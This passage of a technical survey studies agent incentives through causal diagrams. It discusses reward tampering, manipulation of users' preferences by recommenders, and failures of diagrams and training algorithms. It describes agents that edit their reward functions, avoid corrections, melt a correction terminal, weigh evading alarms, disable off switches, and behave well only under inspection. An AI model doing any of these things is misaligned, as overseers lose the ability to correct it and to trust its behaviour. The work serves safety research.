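| edit | 0 | edited | 10 | 0 |
| shortcut | 2 | edited | 10 | 2 |

An agent that scores its plans with the frozen function takes the shortcut, because 2 is the highest score. It has no instrumental control incentive on $\Theta$, because it would still have scored 2 if the function had stayed intact, as it would have under gathering. The diagram is the same as it was with two actions, and so is the certificate, but the agent now destroys its reward function.

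At the next step, the agent plans again with its current reward function, which is now the edited one. Every action scores 10, so it has no reason to deliver another diamond.

This problem is worst for the TI-ignoring agent, which has the strongest certificate. It plans as if later reward functions will not affect its actions. Suppose the episode has five steps and an agent delivers nothing after the shortcut makes all actions score the same. The TI-ignoring agent takes the shortcut on the first step and delivers 2 diamonds. A TI-considering agent foresees that it will stop working, so it gathers for four steps, takes the shortcut on the last one and delivers 6 diamonds. The same incentive leads it to protect its reward function and to avoid the user's corrections.

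Path-specific objectives don't help here, because with gathering as the baseline they give the same scores as the frozen function. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained this way may still systematically affect the delicate state as a side effect of pursuing something else. The agent in the toy model does this, taking the shortcut every time it can.

Koen Holtman, who designs agents with similar objectives, gives an example of what removing the incentive does achieve. A recommender lines up five posts, and the user sees each one only after clicking on the one before. The user clicks on a cat post with a probability of 50 per cent and on a first panda post with a probability of 40 per cent, but after reading one panda post will click on every one that follows. Five cat posts get 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get 2, so an ordinary recommender shows pandas and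 changes the user's taste. A recommender that scores its plans by the user's original taste gives the five panda posts a score of only 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats.

If the first panda post had a 60 per cent chance of a click, the second recommender would value five panda posts at 1.38 clicks. It would show them and turn the user into a panda enthusiast, although it gains nothing from the change. Carey raises this possibility for real recommenders, since the most persuasive videos may also be the ones users would have clicked on anyway.

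### Armstrong and Gorman's objection

In 2021 Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised a more serious objection. They argued that an agent without the incentive can learn to behave exactly as a manipulator would, because other variables contain information about the one the designer neutralised.

One example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players to maximise what those players spend. If a new player loses to someone with an expensive weapon, the player may conclude that the weapon was decisive and buy it. To prevent this, the designer makes the system predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons, $R_0$, rather than the ranking after the match, $R$.

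This works if the match changes only the ranking. Suppose the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. The player learns how to use a sword from either opponent, so the two matches differ only in how they affect the ranking. With the ranking held at $R_0$, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword, and it gains nothing by showing off the expensive one.

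If an equally expensive mace replaces the flashy sword, a player who loses to the mace also learns something about fighting with maces, so the match changes the player's knowledge $K$ as well as the ranking.

| Opponent's weapon | Knowledge $K$ | Ranking $R$ | What the player buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| longsword | of swords | as before | the cheap longsword |
| mace | of maces | mace first | the expensive mace |
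| mace | of maces | as before | never observed |

The system needs the third row to calculate its score, but the situation in that row never occurs. The system's data fit two explanations equally well. Players may buy the mace because they rank it first, in which case the system predicts a cheap purchase in the third row and the design works. Or they may buy it because they have learned about maces. If the system uses the second explanation, it predicts an expensive purchase whatever ranking the designer fills in, so it keeps matching new players against maces as if its objective had not changed.

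The ranking and the knowledge have mutual information, so anyone who knows one can partly guess the other. More data does not necessarily solve the problem. A few players may learn about maces without changing their ranking, but they will be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who buys the mace for its looks and never notices how powerful the weapons are. The system would then base its treatment of every player on this artist. Armstrong and Gorman prefer to fill in a value for some random future event, because nothing the agent does now carries information about it.

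In their 2020 paper, Carey and colleagues warned that the lack of an incentive on a variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. For recommenders, they suggested learning to predict clicks from users who had each seen only one post, before their opinions could begin to drift. Holtman objected that this would leave very little data to learn from.

The risk of reward tampering depends on how the agent computes its score. Suppose an agent has learned from experience to predict its reward, and every edit to the reward function leaves an entry in a log. The designer sets the predictor to treat the function as intact. If the predictor relies on the log entry, it still forecasts a reward of 10 for editing, and the agent edits. An agent that applies its current reward function directly to predicted states avoids this particular failure, because it doesn't have to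 learn from data how reward depends on $\Theta$.

### The reply and the change of name

Everitt and his co-authors agreed with much of the criticism. They replied that an agent may still influence a variable it has no control incentive over, especially when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. In their view, the concept captures the agent's instrumental goals, not everything the agent affects. They therefore renamed the 2020 paper's "control incentive" an "instrumental control incentive" in *Agent Incentives* (2021), to distinguish it from control as a side effect.

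Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to act as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. The new name makes the claim more precise but doesn't address this objection. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, still lists when a system will use one variable as a proxy for another as a question needing further work.

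Holtman describes the same gap by distinguishing direct from indirect incentives. Cutting a path to reward eliminates a direct incentive, but indirect incentives may survive along other paths, so he prefers to write that the technique "suppresses" an incentive rather than removes it. In the game, the system has lost its direct incentive to influence the ranking, but the path through the player's knowledge remains.

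Holtman's remedy is to treat the knowledge the same way as the ranking, and then to do the same with any other variable that shares information with it. Each addition makes the system worse at selling weapons. He remarks that if the designer keeps adding variables, it would be easier to pick the opponents with a random number generator.

### Stability

Farquhar and colleagues deal with side effects by requiring the delicate state to be stable, so that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots, but not when someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet.

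Farquhar and colleagues also draw a comparison with computer systems, where a safe system withstands ordinary behaviour and a secure one withstands attackers. Making users type out a deletion command in full prevents most accidental deletions, but it won't stop anyone who means to delete the work. A secret password protects against both. Path-specific objectives are most useful for systems that are safe in this sense but not secure, and in their view reward tampering is a typical case.

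The shortcut shows that the reward function in the toy model is not stable. One such example is enough to refute stability, but proving stability is much harder because the designer would have to consider every ordinary plan the agent might adopt. Farquhar and colleagues call this an open challenge and add that several earlier designs rely on an unstated assumption of stability.

Unlike the certificate, stability may fail as the agent becomes more capable. A capable agent may know more ways to get the diamonds than a clumsy one, including some that alter the reward function. A tester can estimate the risk by counting how often an agent with nothing to gain from tampering does it by accident. In REALab, the agent trained on secure rewards did so in 6 per cent of episodes. But that figure is for one agent in one room, and a different agent or layout could produce more accidents.

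An isolated reward function is still easier to keep stable than a user's preferences. Engineers can store its file on a separate computer that the agent's ordinary work never touches. They know exactly what the file should contain, so they can compare it with a saved copy and restore it after an accident. The certificate also makes isolation easier, because safeguards against an agent with no incentive to tamper only have to prevent accidents. In the toy model, a confirmation prompt would be enough if it stopped the shortcut from overwriting the file.

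None of this works for preferences. A recommender has to show people things, and what they see affects what they like. Even random recommendations shifted users' preferences in the simulation that Farquhar and colleagues used. People's tastes also can't be restored from a saved copy, and shouldn't be. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think critically and others try to influence them from many directions. Carey considers it an open question when the variables in his own examples, including users' opinions, would withstand unintentional influence.

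The reward process lies between the two cases because it includes both the file and the people who update the function. Engineers who read an agent's reports every day may gradually change their minds about what it should be doing, and moving the file to a separate computer would not prevent that.

### Impact incentives

If stability is in doubt, a designer may want a concept that covers side effects directly. Carey's thesis defines one, called an impact incentive, in a chapter written with colleagues. It compares the variable $W$ under an optimal policy $\pi$ with the same variable under a baseline policy $\pi'$, using a measure of distance $\delta$ and a threshold $c > 0$. There is an incentive to impact $W$ if every optimal policy satisfies

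$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(W^{\pi}, W^{\pi'})\big] > c.$$

The definition of an impact incentive doesn't depend on whether the change to $W$ benefits the agent. In the toy model with the shortcut and a frozen function, the only optimal policy leaves the function edited, while the baseline of gathering leaves it intact. The agent therefore has an impact incentive on $\Theta$ but no instrumental control incentive on it.

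The graphical test changes accordingly and no longer requires arrows leading from $W$ to utility. A diagram admits an impact incentive on $W$ if and only if arrows lead from the decision both to $W$ and to some utility node. If the decision can't reach $W$, then $W$ is the same under every policy. If the decision can't reach utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which leaves $W$ at its baseline value. In all other cases, Carey constructs a model with the incentive by copying the decision, 0 or 1, along both routes. The optimal agent chooses 1, so $W$ is 1, but under a baseline that chooses 0, $W$ is 0.

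This test is much harder to pass than the path test. A useful agent must be able to affect its utility, so it passes only if no chain of arrows leads from its decisions to the reward process. Redesigning the objective cannot achieve that, so the designer must again rely on isolating the reward process from the agent. Current-reward-function optimisation and path-specific objectives both fail the test because they leave the agent able to affect the reward process.

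The test also flags harmless and even welcome behaviour. In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, the TI-ignoring agent walks past the user, who corrects its reward function. If the agent had stood still, the function would have stayed wrong. Relative to that baseline, the agent has an impact incentive on its reward function, even though its designers would be pleased with the correction.

| Agent | Baseline | Reward function under the optimal policy | Instrumental control incentive | Impact incentive |
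|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, editing pays 10 | gather | edited | yes | yes |
| Standard, editing pays 0.5 | gather | intact | yes | no |
| Frozen function, gather or edit | gather | intact | no | no |
| Frozen function, with the shortcut | gather | edited | no | yes |
| TI-ignoring agent in the gridworld | stand still | corrected by the user | no | yes |

Any diagram that admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable also admits an impact incentive on it. A particular numerical model, however, can have the control incentive without the impact incentive, as the second row of the table shows. The agent in that row would lose half its reward if somebody edited its reward function, but it leaves the function as the baseline does. A designer who looked only for impact would miss that the agent has a reason to guard the function.

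### Side effects that depend on the drawing

Impact incentives have another advantage, which Carey illustrates with a Q-learner, an agent that acts on its estimates of how good each action is. If the designer draws the actual reward as the utility, a path runs from the action through the next state to the reward, so the test allows an instrumental control incentive on that state. If the designer instead draws the estimate as the utility, that path disappears, because the estimate depends only on the present state and the action. The agent's influence on the next state then counts as a side effect, even though the agent itself is the same. Carey warns that any harmful influence may still be finely tuned to the agent's objective.

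The same approach would let even the most obvious kind of tampering pass the path test. In the two-action toy model, a trained Q-learner estimates a value of 1 for gathering and 10 for editing, so it edits. If the diagram uses these estimates as its utility, no arrow leads from the reward function to the utility, and the path test does not detect the problem. The estimate for editing is 10 only because earlier rewards came from an edited function, and the diagram omits that history. The impact test still detects the problem, because the decision affects both the reward function and the estimate.

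Everitt and colleagues describe a similar case with two learning components, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions to get good scores from the critic, and the critic learns to predict the actual reward. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state of the world, although it does not meet the single-agent definition of an instrumental control incentive.

### Penalising the impact

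A designer can also penalize distance from the baseline by subtracting $\lambda\,\delta(W^{\pi}, W^{\pi'})$ from the reward, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers call such a penalty an impact measure. In the toy model with the frozen function, a penalty of 2 for leaving the reward function edited lowers the shortcut's score from 2 to 0, so the agent gathers instead, which scores 1.

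Penalizing changes to the reward function gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on that function again. If the baseline is the current reward function, the agent has a reason to avoid the user's corrections.

Carey suggests choosing between the two methods based on what the designer is worried about. A path-specific objective suits a designer who worries about deliberate manipulation but is happy for users to discover new interests. An impact measure suits a designer who knows how the variable should behave and wants the agent to protect it from anyone's influence. His example is a recommender that suppresses posts by political extremists because they would radicalise its users.

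Impact measures also have a practical advantage. Experiments often can't determine the path-specific score, but ordinary ones are enough to measure how often each value of the variable occurs under the agent's policy and under the baseline. A designer can then penalise the difference between the two distributions.

### Incentives to influence a person's rewards

Carroll and colleagues make a similar comparison when the reward function represents a person's preferences. By their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if the best policy makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

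In their example of Bob, a system that judges by preferences recorded when he was already a conspiracy theorist keeps influencing him, although he would return to his old self if it left him alone. His later preferences don't affect the score or anything else in the example, so there is no instrumental control incentive on them by the path test, but there is an incentive under the broader concept because the best policy keeps him as he is. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They describe a therapy chatbot, trained on what a user named Charlie endorses today, that encourages unhealthy habits of thought he might otherwise have come to question.

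They also show that, under weak conditions, a system that maximises people's ratings as they give them will always have an incentive to influence those people if it plans far enough ahead. Shortening its planning horizon can remove some of these incentives, but others may emerge.

Avoiding all such influence can make a system much less useful. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for a system whose users' preferences can change, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Every objective either led to undesirable influence in some cases or was so cautious that doing nothing was the only optimal behaviour in many settings.

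The broader concept also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can describe influence that seems sinister or welcome, depending on the story attached to it. The numbers in the conspiracy example could be exactly the same if the system instead gave Bob exercise classes that he hated at first and later couldn't do without.

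## When the diagram does not match the real system

A certificate describes a diagram, which may not match the real system. How much harm an error does depends on which of the argument's two diagrams contains it. The objective diagram shows how the agent's score depends on its action. The designer chooses what goes into the score, so they can delete arrows from this diagram at will. The world diagram shows what influences what in the agent's environment, and deleting an arrow from it does not remove the real influence.

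In their paper on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues insist that the designer must read an agent's incentives from the objective diagram, because training makes the agent optimal for that diagram. The designer still needs the world diagram to copy most of the objective diagram's arrows from it and to decide which arrows to delete.

### A planning world and a learning world

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, draws the world diagram and the objective diagram side by side. He points out that a model can serve as either a theory or a specification. Suppose a model of a dice game adds a green die and a red die to get the score, and someone observes a 1 on each die and a score of 12. The observation refutes the model if it is a theory, but if it is a specification, the player added the dice incorrectly. The world diagram is a theory and the objective diagram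 is a specification.

Holtman's agents act in a learning world, where they collect a record of their actions and the results. A learning system turns this record into a prediction function that approximates how the world responds to actions. At each step, the agent uses the function to build a second world, the planning world, inside its own computer. It works out the best action there and then performs it in the learning world.

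One of his agents has an input terminal through which its owners can send it an improved reward function. $I_t$ is the signal from the terminal at step $t$, and $X_t$ is everything else in the environment. The first reward function counts new paperclips. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or type in a function that returns $10^{10000}$ at every step. If the planning world is a faithful copy of the learning world, each future reward depends on the signal at that step, so the agent types in the new function. It would try this even if it expected only a 1 per cent chance of getting past the people trying to stop it.

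The safer version plans in a world where the designer has rerouted the arrows, so that every reward depends on the present signal $I_0$ and no later signal affects a later action. In that world, typing in the huge function gets no reward, so the agent makes paperclips. This is in effect the TI-ignoring agent, which plans as if its reward function will never change. In the learning world the terminal still works and all its arrows remain, so the agent's indifference cannot be seen from the learning-world diagram alone.

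The designer draws the planning world's arrows, so an error in the learned prediction function cannot restore the deleted path. The error can still cause harm, because an action that looks harmless in the planning world may wreck the terminal in the real one. Holtman adds that a prediction function can agree with every past observation and still be useless for planning. For example, a lookup table that stores what happened at each step does not use the agent's action, so it cannot predict the effects of actions the agent has not taken. Random exploration and a preference for simpler functions make learning such a function less likely.

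Planning in a deliberately false world also has a drawback. In the safer agent's planning world, people have a terminal that does nothing. In simulations from Holtman's earlier work, these modelled people end up attacking the agent because they cannot correct it. The agent then takes real-world actions from its plan for dealing with them.

### Arrows that nobody drew

The path test can miss an incentive to tamper if the diagram omits a way for the agent to affect its reward function. Suppose the toy agent can gather a diamond or edit its reward function. The designer keeps the function on a locked computer, so the diagram has no arrow from the agent's decision to the function. But a forgotten maintenance script copies configuration files from the agent's workspace to that computer every night. The path test shows no incentive to tamper, yet the agent can change the function by editing a configuration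 file and collect its 10 points.

Freezing the reward function protects against this mistake only if the software freezes it. If the scoring program loads the function from disk at the end of the episode, it uses the edited version, even though the formula on paper contains the initial one.

| What the designer believes | What the system does | Score for gathering | Score for editing |
|---|---|---|---|
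| The function is out of reach | A script copies the agent's files over it | 1 | 10 |
| The function is frozen at the start | The program loads it at the end | 1 | 10 |
| The function is frozen at the start | The program loads it at the start, and a script copies files over it afterwards | 1 | 0 |

The second row is an error in the objective diagram, which an engineer can find by reading the program. The first row is an error about what the agent might be able to reach, and a more capable agent can reach more. In August 2026, OpenAI and METR both reported on an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents under evaluation reached systems that the evaluation's design had assumed they could not.

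### A reward process hidden in the ordinary state

Anyone drawing a causal influence diagram must decide what each variable includes. In the reward tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the state may be the position of dirt and obstacles in the house for a robot vacuum cleaner, while for an agent that acts in the wider world it may be useful to include the whole universe. Neither choice identifies the reward process. Farquhar and colleagues list this problem as a limitation of their own method, because it is unclear how to divide the world into variables in real settings.

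In Holtman's input terminal example, the node $I_t$ contains only the digital signal that reaches the agent. The terminal's metal and plastic belong to $X_t$, which is on the path to reward because paperclips are made of metal. Suppose the agent can make 10 paperclips from its usual supplies, or 12 by melting down the terminal. It melts the terminal, and the owners can no longer send a signal, even though the diagram correctly shows that the agent has no use for the signal. The agent destroys the terminal to get its metal, whereas a shortcut may damage it by accident.

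Holtman's remedy is to change the real world by putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a steady supply of scrap closer by, so that it always has an easier source of metal than the terminal. The designer then relies on the learning system to reproduce these facts in the planning world.

The agent's own computer is a harder case. Suppose a sensor counts paperclips and sends the number to input registers in the computer, and the reward function reads those registers. The agent can raise its score by making paperclips, altering the sensor, or altering the computer so that high numbers appear in the registers. A planning agent is mostly indifferent to what happens to the hardware between its input and its output, so it might damage its safety software while trying to change the registers.

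To discourage this, Holtman first caps the reward at $M$, say 5,000 paperclips a step. If each later step counts for slightly less, by a factor $\gamma$, no plan can then be worth more than

$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t M = \frac{M}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 500,000 for $\gamma = 0.99$. He then surrounds the sensor and the computer with burglar alarms and deducts $200B$ for every step in which an alarm is active. An agent that has a 99 per cent chance of evading the alarms expects to lose at least $0.01 \times 200B = 2B$, more than tampering could ever bring in. At 99.6 per cent the expected loss is only $0.8B$, and tampering may pay. Safety depends once more on how good the agent is at getting past a barrier, which is the dependence the certificate was meant to remove.

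A larger penalty would raise the threshold, but Holtman warns that it would also give the agent a reason to build defences around the alarms, which might endanger bystanders. As bait, he suggests adding a button that gives more reward than $B$, behind a third alarm with a smaller penalty than the others. An agent that learns to fool alarms should go there first, and pressing the button shuts it down. The planning world does not include this shutdown, so the agent has no direct reason to disable it beforehand.

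### A reward function that others read

Current-reward-function optimisation also needs a reward function that nobody else reads and responds to. Suppose the robots in the mine can read each other's reward functions and give diamonds to any robot whose function values sharing. The toy agent can gather one diamond, or it can spend its time rewriting its function to value sharing and receive three from the others.

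| Decision | Diamonds delivered | Score with the function frozen | Path-specific score, with gathering as the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| gather | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| rewrite | 3 | 3 | 0 |

An agent that scores both plans with its initial reward function rewrites that function, because three diamonds score higher than one. The designer froze the arrow from the reward function to the score but overlooked the arrow from the reward function to the other robots. The path-specific score uses the original function everywhere, including in predicting how the other robots behave, so in that calculation they give nothing. Computing this score requires a model of how the other robots would have behaved, which is much more than a saved copy of the original function.

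### A baseline that the agent has already shaped

A designer who fills in a variable with its natural value often takes that value from records made when the agent, or an earlier version of it, was already at work. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, found this problem in a diagram from *Agent Incentives*. In that diagram, a recommender observes a model of the user's original opinions, and its utility is the number of clicks that this model predicts. No arrow leads from the user's later opinions to the predicted clicks, so by the path test the recommender has no incentive to influence those opinions.

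The diagram doesn't show how anyone learned to predict clicks from users' original opinions. Suppose a series of calm posts gets clicks 40 per cent of the time. A series of polarising posts would get clicks 30 per cent of the time if users kept their original opinions, but the posts change those opinions, so the real rate is 60 per cent.

| Data used to fit the predictor | Predicted clicks, calm posts | Predicted clicks, polarising posts | What the recommender shows |
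|---|---|---|---|
| Past users' original opinions and their actual clicks | 40% | 60% | polarising posts |
| Clicks by users whose opinions had not changed | 40% | 30% | calm posts |

Both recommenders fit the same diagram. The first has no record of any opinion changing, but its predictions already reflect the change. If users had been harder to sway, the old records would have shown 30 per cent and the system would have recommended calm posts. It therefore adapts its behaviour to how easily people change their minds, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign that it is influencing users in a goal-directed way. They think the diagram's designers had the second method in mind, but the diagram does not show this.

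They trace the general problem to dependence between mechanisms, their term for the rules that determine each variable from its parents. In the first recommender, the mechanism for predicted clicks depends on the mechanism by which opinions respond to posts. They conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when the mechanisms of all variables other than the agent's decisions are independent of one another.

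Retraining can bring back an incentive to influence users that the original design removed. Engineers might estimate how users' tastes would drift on their own and use that estimate as the baseline. If the estimate comes from last year's logs, the agent gains nothing by influencing users, even if the estimate is wrong. But if the engineers update it every month from the users the current agent serves, this month's influence becomes part of next month's baseline, and any training process that compares results over several months rewards that influence.

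Clean data may not exist. Holtman's version of the counterfactual oracle answers a question as if people would see only a blank screen, but its record contains no case where that happened. Armstrong's earlier design solved this by blanking the screen at random. Holtman suggests also using cases where people received the answer to an unrelated question, since that gave them as little relevant information as a blank screen.

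### Relations that change

The Markov decision process assumes that the world responds to actions in the same way at every step. Everitt and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that people usually take the laws of physics to be uniform over time. That defence works when the state describes the whole universe, but not when a diagram has only a handful of nodes. In such a diagram, the relation between an agent's actions and its reward function depends on passwords, permissions and office routines, which can change over time.

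Suppose that in January a coding agent has no permission to change the repository that contains its reward function. By June it has done good work, and the engineers give it permission. The January certificate no longer describes the system. A designer can make the diagram valid at every step again by adding a node for permissions, but because the engineers' decision depends on what the agent did, the diagram then has a path from action to permission to reward function. That path already existed in January, and the designer had left it out. A frozen reward function would have survived the change, as it survives the maintenance script.

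### How many of the arrows the designer controls

The best defence against these objections is that the designer's choices determine much of an objective diagram. Whoever writes the training program knows which rewards it adds up, how far ahead it looks and which version of the reward function it calls. For example, an engineer can confirm by reading the code that MONA never adds later rewards to the score for an earlier action.

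Suppose a language model is learning to repair software. It edits files and runs commands. A test program and a second language model grade the result, and engineers read samples of the first model's work and adjust the graders.

| Influence that a certificate would have to exclude | What determines whether it exists | Can the designer remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| From later rewards to the score for this action | The training program | Yes |
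| From edited test files to the score | Which copy of the tests the grader runs | Yes, by running a saved copy elsewhere |
| From the model's actions to the grader's machine | The security of the whole system | Only as far as isolation holds |
| From the model's writing to the second model's opinion of it | The grader has to read the work in order to judge it | No |
| From the model's conduct to the engineers' changes to the graders | People | No, unless they stop supervising |

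The defence holds well for the first two rows. The fourth row allows input tampering, because the model can write a code comment that persuades the grader. Freezing the grader would not prevent this, as the MONA team found with its frozen decision-maker. Everitt and colleagues observe that reward tampering can occur when an agent acts in the same environment where its rewards are computed, and giving a language model tools puts it in that position.

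The last row is further complicated because engineers often compare several training runs and keep the one that scores highest. This selection is a kind of optimisation. Like the copying of successful networks in the recommender simulation, it favours anything that raised the final score, including effects that the training program ignored at each step. A diagram of the training program alone would omit this selection.

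### Checking a diagram by intervention

A designer who cannot tell from the code whether an arrow belongs in the diagram can find out by experiment. Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for building the diagram from a list of variables. To test whether $W$ directly influences $V$, the experimenter holds every other variable fixed, changes $W$ and watches $V$. Repeating this for every pair gives the causal arrows.

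The procedure also has to discover which variables are decisions and which are utilities. Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75. Going right finds the cheese with probability

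$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7.$$

If the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, going right succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it doesn't adapt when somebody widens the pipe. To separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it, the experimenter makes getting the cheese no longer depend on the mouse's position. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means of getting the cheese.

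The same experiment can check a certificate. In the toy model, the experimenter varies the reward that an edited reward function gives and retrains the agent each time. A standard agent edits the function when that reward is 10 and gathers when it is 0.5. An agent scored by the frozen function gathers in both cases. The changes have to be large, because a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 would alter neither agent's behaviour and would make the standard agent look safe.

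Experimenters must retrain the system for each intervention, because most trained policies do not adapt on their own. They are like a thermostat, which does not adjust when somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process, rather than the finished policy, as the agent. Retraining a simulated mouse many times takes little compute, but a new training run of a large language model for every intervention would take far more. An experimenter also cannot set an overseer's beliefs to an arbitrary value.

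Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Separate groups of connected decisions and utilities belong to separate agents, and each group has at least one of both.
- Every agent responds optimally to every intervention, which trained networks seldom do.
- An agent that is indifferent between policies always breaks the tie in the same way.
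- Only decisions adapt for the sake of what happens downstream.
- The experimenter can replace the rule for any variable with any other rule.

In an assistance game, where the first assumption fails, the procedure wrongly merges the human and the robot into a single agent because they share one utility.

The experimenter also chooses the list of variables, and the experiments cannot check that choice. If the experimenter leaves out the real utility but includes its parents, the procedure labels the parents as utilities. If the terminal's metal is part of a large node called "environment", no experiment on that node as a whole will reveal that the agent has a use for the terminal. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that one knows how to measure and set, and acknowledge that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure finds an agent.

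The procedure exposed one mistaken diagram, of the actor-critic system in which the actor follows the critic's predictions of reward. Paul Christiano had pointed out that somebody could reasonably draw only the critic as an agent. In that diagram, neither the state nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's decision to its utility, so the path test finds no incentive to control them, even though the system as a whole is trying to. The experiments identify the actor as a second agent, and the single-agent test does not apply to a diagram with two agents. If the designer treats the pair as one agent that chooses actions for reward, the test finds incentives to control both the state and the reward.

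Later work adds mechanisms to the diagrams but still needs assumptions. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) applies the extended diagrams to Newcomb's problem, in which somebody predicts a player's choice before the player makes it. A node for the player's policy lets the diagram show that the prediction depends on the player's disposition and not on the later act. Such a node would also show how an agent's policy influences an engineer who studies it before rewriting the reward function. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) gives a graphical test for which mechanisms an agent's best response depends on in a game with several agents. A designer can use the test to predict which experiments should change the agent's behaviour.

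Researchers have also begun to use AI assistants to run such analyses. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) recommends that an assistant help prepare data, choose an algorithm and explain results, but not interfere with the statistical tests or the search for the graph. Causal discovery methods often determine only part of a graph, and users easily infer more from the result than the assumptions support.

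## When the trained agent does not pursue the objective in the diagram

A designer can use the path test to work out what an optimal policy for the stated objective has to gain. But training yields whatever policy the learning algorithm reached after a limited number of trials, in the situations that came up. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this in the reward tampering paper. Their design principles concern the training objective, and they leave for later work any goals that a trained model might acquire on its own.

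The distinction between outer and inner alignment comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Outer alignment is the fit between the training objective and what the designer wants, while inner alignment is the fit between the training objective and what the trained model pursues. A proof that an agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward concerns only outer alignment, so it can be correct even if the trained model seeks out and rewrites its reward function.

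The gap can also work in the designer's favour, as when an agent never discovers that it could tamper.

### Algorithms that optimise something else

The action that takes place can differ from the one the agent chose, for example because a supervisor overrides the agent or a worn motor turns one movement into another. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add this to the Markov decision process as a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ takes place in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who studies the agent before letting it proceed. The usual learning algorithms all aim for the same policy when actions are not modified, but they can aim for different policies when actions are modified.

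In the test environment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. In either place, it can complete the task properly, exploit a flaw in the reward function, or abort.

| Place | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 | −3 |

Ten per cent of the time, the agent lands in the place it did not choose. Whenever it enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation and aborts the real episode if the simulated agent exploits the flaw.

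Q-learning records each result under the action that took place. When the supervisor aborts, Q-learning assigns the −3 to aborting, so its estimate for exploiting the flaw in reality stays at 3. That estimate comes from occasions early in training when the simulated agent happened to behave. Q-learning values a move into reality by its estimate for the best action there, which is 3. The agent therefore goes to reality, tries to exploit the flaw, and gets caught almost every time.

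Sarsa, another common algorithm, values a move by the action that follows it instead of the best action available. When overrides exist, a programmer has to decide which following action to use. "Virtual" Sarsa draws one from the agent's own policy and behaves like Q-learning. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action that was executed, here the abort, so it learns that reality is worth −3 and chooses the simulation. If it lands in reality by accident, it still tries to exploit the flaw, because its estimates don't connect exploiting it with the abort.

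Evolution strategies try slightly altered policies and move towards those that earn more total reward, without estimating the value of individual actions. In this environment they found the optimal policy, which behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality.

| Policy | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | exploits | −2.6 |
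| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |
| An honest policy, for comparison | reality | completes | completes | 1.8 |

The averages follow from the rewards and the 10 per cent chance of landing in the wrong place. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs ended in the same choices. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, although these agents earn the least, because their failure makes the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

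Their proofs show more generally that, whatever the override, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge on a policy that would be optimal if no override existed. The proofs assume an agent that keeps a table of estimates and repeatedly tries every action in every state. A supervisor who always blocks some action breaks that assumption, because the agent never learns what the action does.

Langlois and Everitt then apply the path analysis to a diagram of what each algorithm optimises, which can differ from the diagram of the world that produced the data. The diagram for Q-learning admits no incentive to get round overrides. The one for empirical Sarsa admits an incentive to steer towards states with fewer overrides, such as places hidden from the supervisor. The one for evolution strategies also admits an incentive to shape the policy so that it passes inspection.

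Two gridworlds from the DeepMind collection that includes Boat Race show the drawback of ignoring overrides. In one, the agent can disable its off switch on the way to the goal. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch but avoided the whisky. Individual runs of virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies at the off switch, probably because the learning rate was fixed. A designer who wants good behaviour in both can record the move the drunk agent intended, so that the randomness counts as part of the environment. Q-learning then learns to avoid the whisky.

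To prove that the trained agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward, the diagram therefore has to show the objective that the training algorithm converges to. If the algorithm converges to a different objective, the proof doesn't apply to the trained agent. The choice of algorithm may also determine whether a current-reward-function agent is TI-ignoring or TI-considering.

### Selection among myopic learners

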